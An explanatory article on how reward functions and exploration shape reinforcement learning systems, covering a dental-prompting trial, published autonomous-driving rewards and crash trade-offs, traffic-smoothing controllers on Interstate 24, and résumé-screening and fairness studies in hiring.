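The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 of them in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. They left out the other seven because the system had saved their data incorrectly. The service that ran the algorithm went down twice, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. During these outages, their phones used the last schedule they had downloaded.

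Trella and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. For each of 16 situations, they re-ran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts made no difference in that situation, to see whether chance could produce the same pattern. The algorithm learned that an evening prompt was worth sending to people who had brushed badly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, and chance was an unlikely explanation. It also learned, again probably not by chance, that a morning prompt was not worth sending to people who had brushed for about 100 seconds, received prompts 45% of the time and opened the app. For people who had brushed badly, received prompts 45% of the time and not opened the app, the apparent benefit of a morning prompt was probably luck.

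This pattern is roughly what the designers expected, but it doesn't measure how much frequent prompts wear people out. The algorithm estimates the reward after the penalty, so its estimates combine the effect on brushing with the designers' guess about how tiring the prompts are. Also, nobody in the trial had a version without the penalty. Trella and colleagues left the main question, whether the prompts improved brushing, to a separate analysis.

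The penalty may also have applied only rarely. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app sent prompts at 34.3% of decisions. A person needs at least ten prompts in a week of 14 decisions to get above the 0.8 threshold. If prompts went out at random at the reported rate, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The other part of the penalty requires an average score above 111 seconds, and three quarters of the recent averages in the trial were at or below about 100.

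The app sent few prompts partly because of the rule that turns the algorithm's estimates into decisions. Even when the algorithm is confident that a prompt makes no difference to the reward, the rule sends one about a third of the time. (The designers say 30%, but the constants they list give 35%.) The actual rate was almost the same, so the app might have sent few prompts even without a penalty.

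### A redesign that learns when to send

Gullapalli and colleagues found a more basic problem with the timing of the prompts. The app scheduled them using the brushing times that people gave before the trial, and never updated those times. In the 1,808 half-day windows in which the app sent a prompt and the person also brushed, 47.6% of the prompts came after the brushing. A late prompt can't improve that session, but it can still annoy the person. Late prompts also make the algorithm underestimate how useful well-timed prompts would be. The penalty can't correct this, because it depends on how many prompts people have had and how well they brush, not on whether a prompt comes before or after brushing.

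A second trial is now testing a redesigned version. The app predicts when each person will brush and schedules the prompt earlier if the prediction is uncertain. It now sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5, so the decision no longer depends on a reward or a penalty. In early results from 20 people, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the windows in which they brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times they had reported themselves. These figures don't measure whether people brushed better.

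At that fixed rate, the old average Ā stays around 0.5. A good brusher would therefore be over the old threshold about half the time, and the first design treated that much prompting as almost never worthwhile. If the experts' original guess was right, we would expect the new app to wear these people out.

The new trial can partly test this. Its control group gets ordinary feedback on brushing but no coaching from the app, according to a registry listing on Veeva, and the study lasts 19 weeks. If prompts lose their effect, the difference between the groups should shrink over that time. Because the app sends prompts at random, some people will get many in one week and few in the next. Researchers could compare how well the next prompt works after each kind of week to estimate the delayed harm that the first designers had to guess. The trial plans to enrol 230 people and end in September 2027,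 according to a listing on Decentrialz.

Even a good estimate of that harm would only help the app improve brushing, which is a proxy for healthy teeth. In a trial reported by Contemporary Pediatrics (2025), text messages to parents improved several habits, including the use of fluoride toothpaste, but had no effect on their children's tooth decay over two years. Those parents reported their own habits, whereas Oralytics records brushing with a sensor, so its proxy may be better. But Oralytics's target is total brushing over only 70 days, and it excludes any brushing people do after the prompts stop.

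## Driving: what a reward function implies about crashes

A car crash usually comes within seconds of the mistake that caused it, so a driving system doesn't need a long horizon to connect the two. With steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash three seconds away keeps 74% of its weight. But crashes are rare, while progress, speed and comfort earn a little reward at every step. Over many kilometres, these rewards can outweigh the penalty for a crash.

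### Why driving rewards have so many parts

Passengers want to arrive soon, unhurt and without feeling sick, and other people on the road want the car to obey the rules and keep its distance. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists eight things that a driving reward should count: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. Designers usually multiply each by a weight and add up the results.

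Even progress is hard to score. If the car earns reward in proportion to how much of the route it completes, a taxi service that always drops people halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second. Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours in court or time in prison, which have no common unit. Comfort depends partly on what passengers believe, since a driver who brakes late but safely can still frighten them.

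Travel and crashes can be compared by valuing both in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar, one death cancels out the value of 11.6 million kilometres. The crash penalties in published driving rewards are equivalent to far fewer kilometres.

### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

Take a reward function that gives 1 point per metre and −1,000 per crash. A parked car earns nothing. A car that crashes every 2 km earns 2,000 points between crashes and loses 1,000, so it comes out ahead of the parked car. One that crashes every 500 metres loses more than it earns. The break-even point is:

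penalty per crash / reward per metre = 1,000 / 1 = 1,000 metres

Under this reward function, driving earns more than standing still as long as crashes are more than 1 km apart. Changing the discount factor γ doesn't change this if the risk is the same at every moment, because discounting then shrinks the reward for progress and the penalty for crashes equally.

The penalty matters even less for a car that is already fairly safe. Suppose one policy crashes every 100,000 km, and another drives 1% faster but crashes twice as often. In the time the first covers 100,000 km, it earns 100 million points and loses 1,000. The second covers 101,000 km, earns 101 million and loses about 2,000, so its total is almost a million points higher.

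Even with such a reward, a drive without a crash scores higher than the same drive with one, so the system isn't rewarded for crashing on purpose. The best policy avoids every crash it can avoid without losing progress. The relative weight of crashes and progress matters when the car has to give up progress for safety, such as by slowing down near a parked van because a child might run out from behind it.

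### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions, most of which designers can make before training anything. Failing any of the first five shows a flaw, while failing one of the last three is a warning. The team tried the checks on 19 publications about reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

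| Check | Problem it looks for | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 publications used shaping |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | A clearly worse drive earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained system earns reward through unwanted behaviour | One mild case |
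| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | All 10 |
| 6. Redundancy | Two terms penalise the same harm | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the system behaves well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the full reward, γ, the step length or when a run ends | 9 of 10 |

Trial and error may explain why the fourth check found so little, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles to collect points would probably change the reward before publishing. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs is an example of the sixth problem, because a collision also leads to repairs.

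### Comparing a crash with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second outcome. The researchers could calculate the total reward for both outcomes under nine of the ten reward functions they examined closely, since crashes were impossible in the tenth study. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

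The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, uses a reward function that gives 1 point per metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Leaving the lane subtracts another 2 points. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

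In another study, from 2019, a car earns about 5 points for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed and loses 10 for a crash. About two tenths of a second of driving at that speed makes up for a crash. A car that drives halfway and then crashes earns about 600 points, while one that stays parked loses 50 because the reward subtracts a little for every step.

Knox and colleagues left out discounting in these calculations because a drive has an end, although most of the studies discounted rewards in training. They also had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but the gaps between the totals are mostly too large for these assumptions to matter.

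### How much risk the other two rewards accept

The two remaining reward functions correctly rank the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked would be better. Driving is a gamble between a successful trip and a crash, and it breaks even when:

successful trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (success − parked)

Each word stands for the total reward of that outcome. Since the crash happens halfway along the route, the distance driven per crash is the number of successful trips per crash plus a half, multiplied by the length of the route.

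| | LeTS-Drive (driving through crowds) | Crossing a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Length of route | 40 m | 20 m |
| Successful trip | −31.4 | 0.8 |
| Parked until time runs out | −120 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Successful trips per crash at break-even | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| Distance per crash at break-even | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

(For LeTS-Drive, the paper prints −515.71 as the total for a crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its final answer of 1.02 km is correct only with the full penalty, so the table uses that.)

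At the junction, a car that crashes on one crossing in six earns about as much reward on average as one that waits until time runs out. The crash penalties look large beside the other rewards, but the routes are short and waiting greatly reduces the total reward.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. All nine reward functions permit a higher crash rate than this estimate. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, permits a rate 2,000 times as high.

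This implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km between crashes, and a typical driver of the same age about 75,000 km. At 1 point per metre, the crash penalty would have to be about 2 million points to match the drunk teenager and about 75 million to match the typical driver.

The comparison is a bit unfair to LeTS-Drive. Its car averages about 5 km/h, so many of its collisions would be bumps that nobody reports to the police, although it could still hit pedestrians. All ten closely examined rewards were for research, so we can't infer from their failures how companies train cars for public roads.

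A more practical objection is that a large penalty could stop the system from learning to drive. At first it crashes constantly, so it may learn to stay still, which does score better than driving that badly. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves. The penalty has to reach its full value by the end of training, since a level suited to a beginner would be much too low for a competent driver.

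### Rewarding a style of driving

The potential-based shaping described for sepsis leaves the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no such guarantee in the driving papers. Eight of the ten papers they examined closely clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the real goal.

Some reward functions penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. One penalised having the turn signal on. Good drivers follow these rules most of the time but sometimes have to break them. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the designers noticed that their car didn't take the best line through bends because they had rewarded it for staying in the middle of the track.

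Knox and colleagues distinguish between trading off two real goals and sacrificing a real goal for a proxy. If fuel and collisions are weighted correctly, burning more fuel to avoid a collision is a good trade-off. But a system that stays in the middle of the lane and hits someone has sacrificed safety for something nobody wanted for its own sake.

Simpler rewards can also work better in practice. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues rewarded a simulated car mainly for the share of its route it completed. Breaking a rule either ended the drive or reduced the reward for progress. With more driving experience per policy update, a standard learning algorithm failed on a popular shaped reward but improved on the simple one. Their system scored 64 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark of long routes, well ahead of earlier reinforcement learning systems with more complicated rewards. On nuPlan,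 a benchmark built from recorded traffic, it scored 91.3 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it.

A simple reward can penalize crashes too little. If a crash only ends the drive, the car loses the reward for the progress it would have made but keeps the reward for its progress so far. Crashing halfway would then score higher than staying parked, unless the designers added a large enough penalty.

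### Experts who scored one step at a time

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people come to write faulty rewards. They gave 30 people an hour to train a system on a small task. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. More than half were doctoral students. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their system finished in the top ten.

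The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The system can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards: one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

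The goal translates directly into a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from this reward. Even so, 97% of the participants used a shaped reward, and 53% ended up with a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of these mistakes appeared only when the food and water were far apart.

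Booth and colleagues found the main cause in what the participants said as they worked. 83% judged how good each situation was by itself and gave it a matching number. Only 30% mentioned that the algorithm would add the numbers up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
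| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. The system earns 2.7 points on the way to the food and 1 point for eating once. It then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty, for a total of −5.3 over 19 steps. If it stays by the water and keeps drinking, it can earn up to 5.7 points in the same time. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to stay by the water and never eat.

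The driving rewards contain a similar mistake. A penalty of 10 is small compared with the hundreds of points a car collects during a drive, though it looks severe next to the 5 points for a good step.

Trial and error didn't reliably fix these problems. Participants tried about four reward functions on average. Of those who tried more than one, 22 settled on a function that worked at least in the easy layouts, but 15 of these 22 had discarded another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's final choice scored 1,031 with one of these algorithms, while an earlier attempt had scored 138,092.

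In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues trained systems on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors (γ). How well a reward function did at γ = 0.99 barely predicted how well it did at γ = 0.8 (rank correlation 0.07). So a designer who tunes a reward at a short horizon can't assume it will still work at a longer one.

The study covered only one toy task, and a researcher would spend much more than an hour on a real project. But a driving reward has many more terms and covers many more situations than the reward for this grid, and there is usually no agreed score to check it against.

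### A one-second pause before braking

Engineers can make the same kind of trade-off without a reward function. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to hold back hard braking for one second at this point, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, and the human operator could take over.

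When the pause ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. The system would brake at full force only if this could prevent the collision entirely, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber had also set the manufacturer's emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving.

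Engineers designed the braking system by hand rather than training it with a reward. But like the designer of a reward function, they had to weigh a small, frequent problem (needless braking) against a rare, terrible one. At about 70 km/h, the car could not have stopped in 1.2 seconds, so the pause alone did not make the collision unavoidable. But hard braking can slow a car by about 25 km/h in one second, and a slower impact is less likely to kill. Uber later removed the pause.

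### Saving other drivers' fuel on Interstate 24

A driving reward can also count benefits to people outside the car. In heavy traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back along the road. The repeated acceleration wastes fuel. In the CIRCLES project, a group of American universities and partners wanted to find out whether a few automated cars could smooth out these waves. Their goal was to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

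The project tested 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, as described in Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The cars drove among ordinary traffic in the morning rush hour. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tried controllers based on mathematical models as well as on AI.

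In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) penalised their learned controllers for fuel use at every step, so that the penalties added up to the total fuel burned. A single reward at the end of each run, based on the fuel economy of all the cars, would have been hard to learn from, as a reward for survival is in sepsis treatment. The designers started from the sum they wanted, so they avoided the mistake that Booth and colleagues' participants made.

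Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the weights for a version that controlled acceleration directly:

reward = −0.06 × (average fuel use of 25 cars) − 0.02 × acceleration² − 0.005 × (time gap to the car ahead) − 0.6 if the gap is outside the allowed range

The 25 cars are the automated car and the 24 cars with simulated human drivers behind it, so the automated car's own fuel is only a small part of the first term. The acceleration term is for comfort and also saves fuel. The last two terms are there because the car could otherwise save the most fuel by stopping. Lichtlé and colleagues trained the system on stretches of 50 seconds, and a car that covers less distance in a fixed time burns less fuel.

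The reward formula has no penalty for crashes. The designers instead used a constraint, a fixed rule that overrides the learned controller and brakes hard if the car gets too close to the one ahead. The controller used on the road adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary cruise control, and the car had further safety systems.

Jang and colleagues tested the final controller in simulations where 4% of the vehicles were automated. The table compares the results with human driving. The ranges cover two versions of the software that suggested target speeds to the cars.

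| Traffic | Fuel per mile | Traffic flow | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 17.5–23.0% lower | 1.7–2.7% higher | 2.1–2.3% lower |
| Bottleneck | 2.9% lower | 14.7% higher | 9.2% higher |
| Free-flowing | almost unchanged | 1.5–1.6% higher | almost unchanged |

The final controller combined one trained for low speeds with one trained for high speeds. In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed controller alone cut fuel use by 25–29% but slowed the traffic by 28–34%. A reward based mainly on fuel could easily favour this controller, though few drivers would accept the slowdown. In the simulation, the combined controller behaved just like the high-speed one when traffic was flowing freely, so it kept the traffic moving without these fuel savings.

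Results from the road are less precise. In a 2025 post on the Berkeley AI research blog, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, members of the team reported a trend of 15 to 20% energy savings around the controlled cars. They tracked the traffic with roadside cameras and estimated fuel use from each vehicle's movements, so the figure depends on the accuracy of both the tracking and the fuel model. It applies only to traffic near the controlled cars, not to the whole motorway.

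## Hiring: this round's best candidates against what is learned over years

An employer that rejects a good applicant usually never finds out, because it sees how people perform only if it hires them. In simulated driving, by contrast, the crash a mistake causes appears in the training data. Each hiring round gives a company new employees and information about which applicants succeed. Hiring the applicants predicted to perform best gives the best expected result for the current round, but the company then learns little about the kinds of people it keeps rejecting.

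*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compares two résumé-screening algorithms that handle this trade-off differently. The data are 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company in the United States received between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters decided whom to interview based on an online form, without meeting applicants, and rejected about 95% of them. The company hired about one in ten of the people it interviewed.

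Interviews take skilled employees away from other work, so Li and colleagues wanted the algorithms to find applicants whom the company would hire if it interviewed them. An applicant who would get and accept an offer counts as 1, and anyone else counts as 0.

### A greedy rule and an optimistic one

The greedy algorithm learned from the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It predicts each new applicant's chance of being hired from education, work history, demographics and the type of job, and picks the applicants with the highest predictions. Li and colleagues ran it on the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019 and had it pick as many people as the recruiters had picked. After every 100 applicants, they retrained it on the results for the people it had picked.

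The exploring algorithm starts with the same predictions but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted hiring chance + α × uncertainty

This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which ranks people by the top of the plausible range instead of the middle. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. The uncertainty depends on how unusual the applicant is:

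uncertainty = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ lists the averages, and V measures how much variation the training data already contain. With a single characteristic, the formula is the distance from the average divided by √V. Four times as much data of the same kind therefore halves the bonus.

Suppose the algorithm rates one applicant at 0.30 ± 0.02 and another at 0.25 ± 0.10, where the margins already include α. The greedy rule picks the first applicant, who has the higher estimate. The optimistic rule adds the margin to each estimate, which gives 0.32 and 0.35, and picks the second. If the company interviews more people like the second applicant, the margin might shrink to 0.03 while the estimate stays at 0.25. Their score would then be 0.28, and the rule would go back to picking people like the first. But the estimate might instead rise to 0.35,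 and the company would then have found good applicants whom the greedy rule would have kept passing over.

A greedy rule can get stuck on a mistake. If applicants of some kind have a true 35% chance of being hired after an interview, there is a 12% chance that the company hires none of the first five it interviews. The company's estimate for them then drops, so it stops interviewing them and gets no new data to correct the estimate. The exploration bonus makes this less likely because it stays large until the company has interviewed enough of them.

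The exploring algorithm is a bandit algorithm, so it doesn't model how today's interviews might change who applies next year. It does give some weight to what the company will learn from today's interviews, so it can trade some of this round's results for later ones without a discount factor. The parameter α determines how much it trades.

### More hires from fewer interviews

| | Recruiters | Greedy algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
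|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hiring yield (share of interviewees hired) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

If the estimated yields for the algorithms are right, making ten hires would take about 100 interviews with the recruiters' choices, 31 with the greedy algorithm's and 37 with the exploring algorithm's. The exploring algorithm would therefore need about six more interviews than the greedy one, but far fewer than the recruiters.

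Nobody programmed the exploring algorithm to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants, and the algorithm gave them slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because their other characteristics were less common in the data.

When Li and colleagues also hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of its interviews fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and its yield fell slightly. A quota worked much worse, reducing the greedy algorithm's yield to about 10% when its picks had to match the make-up of the applicant pool. Applications arrive continuously, and the quota forced the algorithm to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every hundred applications, whether that batch contained several strong ones or none.

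### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose, so nobody knows whether it would have hired them. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

One comparison included only people the company had interviewed. The researchers modelled the recruiters' choices to give each applicant a recruiter score, then compared the top half by that score with the top half by the exploring algorithm's score. Where the two disagreed, the company had hired 16.6% of the algorithm's picks and 6.3% of the recruiters' picks. But this comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, because they may be good at screening out hopeless applicants, who then never appear among the interviewees.

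The yields in the table come from weighting the results of people the company interviewed, as in off-policy evaluation of sepsis treatment. This works only if the data include everything recruiters based their choices on. That is fairly plausible here, because recruiters saw little beyond the standard form. However, they saw which university each applicant had attended, while the data recorded only things like its rank.

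The remaining approach uses the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, the strictest ones should have chosen better applicants. But the company was no more likely to hire the applicants they chose than those chosen by lenient recruiters, which supports the weighting.

Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. Based on the paper's standard errors, this gap of 2.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be chance. Borderline applicants may also be more alike than applicants in general. Still, the estimate that relies on random assignment shows a much smaller improvement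 than a near-tripling of the yield.

### Learning over the years, in simulation

Li and colleagues found no evidence that either algorithm learned over the 16 months. Their data do not show the expected pattern, in which a greedy algorithm does better early and an exploring one does better later by using what it has discovered. The two algorithms' estimated yields were nearly identical by the end, and the share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen by the exploring algorithm did not fall.

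Part of the problem is that the study used old records. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five, whereas in real use it would have learned from all 50.

So they simulated a change large enough to notice, raising Black applicants' hiring chance during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring algorithm soon chose almost only Black applicants, while the greedy one took much longer to catch up because it interviewed so few of them. When they lowered a minority group's hiring chance instead, the exploring algorithm chose far fewer applicants from that group, so exploration does not guarantee diversity in the long run.

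This extreme scenario shows how the algorithm would react to a big change, not how often such changes happen. The benefit Li and colleagues found in real applications comes mainly from predicting better than recruiters, which the greedy algorithm also does. So far, only theory and simulation support the company's long-term gain from exploring.

### From a passed interview to good work

A hire is also a proxy for what the employer wants. An employer could reward a screening algorithm when an applicant passes the interview, gets an offer, starts work, stays for 30 days, or does the job well. The later outcomes are closer to the employer's goal, but they take longer to observe and are known for fewer applicants. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in Li and colleagues' training data, only 296 had a performance rating.

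Each step also reflects something other than ability. Counting only accepted offers, for instance, favours people who are likely to say yes, perhaps because they have few alternatives. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) similarly note that records of behaviour mix up whether people are qualified, whether they want the job, and whether they were shown it. Li and colleagues checked the effect of counting only accepted offers by rewarding all offers instead. The pattern was similar, with under 2% of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants under the greedy algorithm and about 15% under the exploring one.

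The study's evidence on later performance is thin. Among 233 hires, people with higher exploring scores were more likely to be promoted, but among the 180 with ratings, the exploring score had no clear relationship to getting a top rating. People with higher recruiter scores were less likely to get a top rating, which may be partly because the data include only people who were hired. Someone who looked weak on paper and still got hired probably did unusually well in the interviews, and may have been better than colleagues who looked strong on paper.

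A randomised experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) followed applicants much further along this chain. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines, according to the paper's August 2025 version. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

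The table compares applicants assigned to the AI with those assigned to a human. The last column divides each effect by the one before it to show how much each step added.

| Outcome | Effect of an AI interview | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 12% more likely (9.73% against 8.70%) | +12% |
| Started the job | 18% more likely | about +5% |
| Still employed after a month | 17% more likely | about −1% |
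| Productivity of those hired | no decline | |

The later outcomes matter because recruiters gave higher scores to people the AI had interviewed. If recruiters had only become more lenient, the extra hires should have been weaker and more likely to drop out. Instead, job starts and one-month retention rose by more than offers did. The AI seems to have given recruiters better information, perhaps because it covered the required topics more consistently. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's own university, reports that about half of the firm's recruiters had expected retention to be worse.

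The article also says that among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. In the 2025 version of the paper, that figure is for people who had accepted an offer, some of whom never started. Among those who started, the two groups seem to have stayed about equally often.

For this change, then, offers were a reasonable guide to what happened a month later, and slightly understated it. That doesn't make offers a safe reward for a screening algorithm, since a proxy that holds for one change can fail for another, as in the heart-rhythm drug trial. The experiment changed how recruiters got their information, not which applicants an algorithm picked. A month is also a short time, even in a call centre, and says little about careers in consulting. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position with the firm after the study ended.)

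### When hiring changes who is qualified

Neither of Li and colleagues' algorithms accounts for how hiring affects future applicants. People decide whether to study partly based on the jobs they could get, so today's hiring affects who is qualified years from now. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models this feedback mathematically.

The model has two groups with the same range of natural ability. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs. A better reputation makes it easier for the next generation to acquire skills, because members of a successful group have access to more resources. If one group starts behind, fewer of its members train, fewer get skilled jobs, and its reputation stays low. This cycle can continue forever even if employers ignore group membership and hire strictly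 on skills.

Hu and Chen's remedy applies only to entry-level jobs, where employers have to hire the same proportion of each group. They can still hire the most skilled people within each group, so the hiring threshold is lower for the group that is behind. After that first job, workers move to a permanent market, where employers judge them only by their own record.

To see why the gap closes, suppose that 70% of qualified workers and 40% of unqualified ones work hard. Hard work brings good results 90% of the time. Among people who don't work hard, the qualified get good results 50% of the time and the unqualified 20%. The overall rates are then:

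qualified: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

unqualified: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

If the share of qualified workers is 20 percentage points lower in one group, its rate of good results is only 0.2 × (0.78 − 0.48) = 6 points lower, so the groups' reputations differ less than their qualifications did. If that leaves a gap of at most 6 points in the next generation's qualifications, the following gap in results is at most 1.8 points, and the gaps continue to shrink towards zero. Once the groups are equal, employers would hire equal proportions anyway, so the rule is no longer needed.

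This depends on several conditions. A gap in reputation must not cause a larger gap in qualifications, which is asserted more than derived in the proof. If a 6-point gap in reputation led to another 20-point gap in qualifications, the groups would never converge. Employers in the permanent market must also judge everyone by the same standard. And the rule has to cover the whole labour market, because a group's reputation depends on how all its members are doing. A single company following the rule would bear the cost of hiring differently but could hardly change a group's reputation alone.

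Hu and Chen also prove that the equal outcome can leave some workers better off and nobody worse off than hiring without the rule. This holds if employers want more skilled workers than they can find, even at the highest wage they will pay. In that case, people from the favoured group who lose entry-level jobs would not have got permanent ones anyway. But the proof compares only the final states. Hu and Chen say that outcomes along the way may not be fair by any standard, and their model doesn't estimate how many years it would take to reach the equal outcome.

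### The price of fairness in one round and in many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, calculate what fairness costs a decision-maker who chooses once and one who chooses repeatedly. Their example is a bank that lends to two groups with different average credit scores. Repaying a loan raises a person's score and defaulting lowers it. A policy counts as fair if the groups' average scores end up close enough together, and the price of fairness is the share of profit that the best fair policy gives up:

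price of fairness = 1 − (profit of the best fair policy / profit of the best policy)

In a single round, this price can be close to 1, meaning that fairness costs the bank nearly all its profit, even if the two groups have almost the same distribution of scores. The bank has only one round to close the gap, so it may have to make loans that will probably lose money, or refuse profitable loans to the better-off group because those loans would raise that group's scores.

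A bank that plans over many rounds can invest in borrowers who are not yet profitable. Suppose a borrower has a 45% chance of repaying, and the bank gains 1 if the borrower repays and loses 1 otherwise. The expected profit is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so a bank that considers only this round refuses the loan. But if repaying adds 10 points to the borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 5, the expected change in the score is 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 5 = +1.75 points. After enough loans, the borrower may become profitable.

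Jabbari and Wang prove that a bank that lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise can bring the price of fairness close to zero over a long enough period. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised each round's profit.

The proof relies on generous assumptions. Scores have a maximum, so the groups can become equal as people in both reach the top. The definition of fairness has to allow any gap caused by people too risky to lend to at all. The bank adds up its profits without discounting, so it doesn't matter how long the early losses last. An employer also risks that someone it trains will take the new skills to a competitor.

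Employers also need a way to check whether a hiring policy is fair. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that if an organisation checks this only among people it accepted, the measured unfairness is always zero, because the selection rate in that sample is 100% for both groups. An employer could therefore reject all but one of the good applicants from one group and still pass the check.

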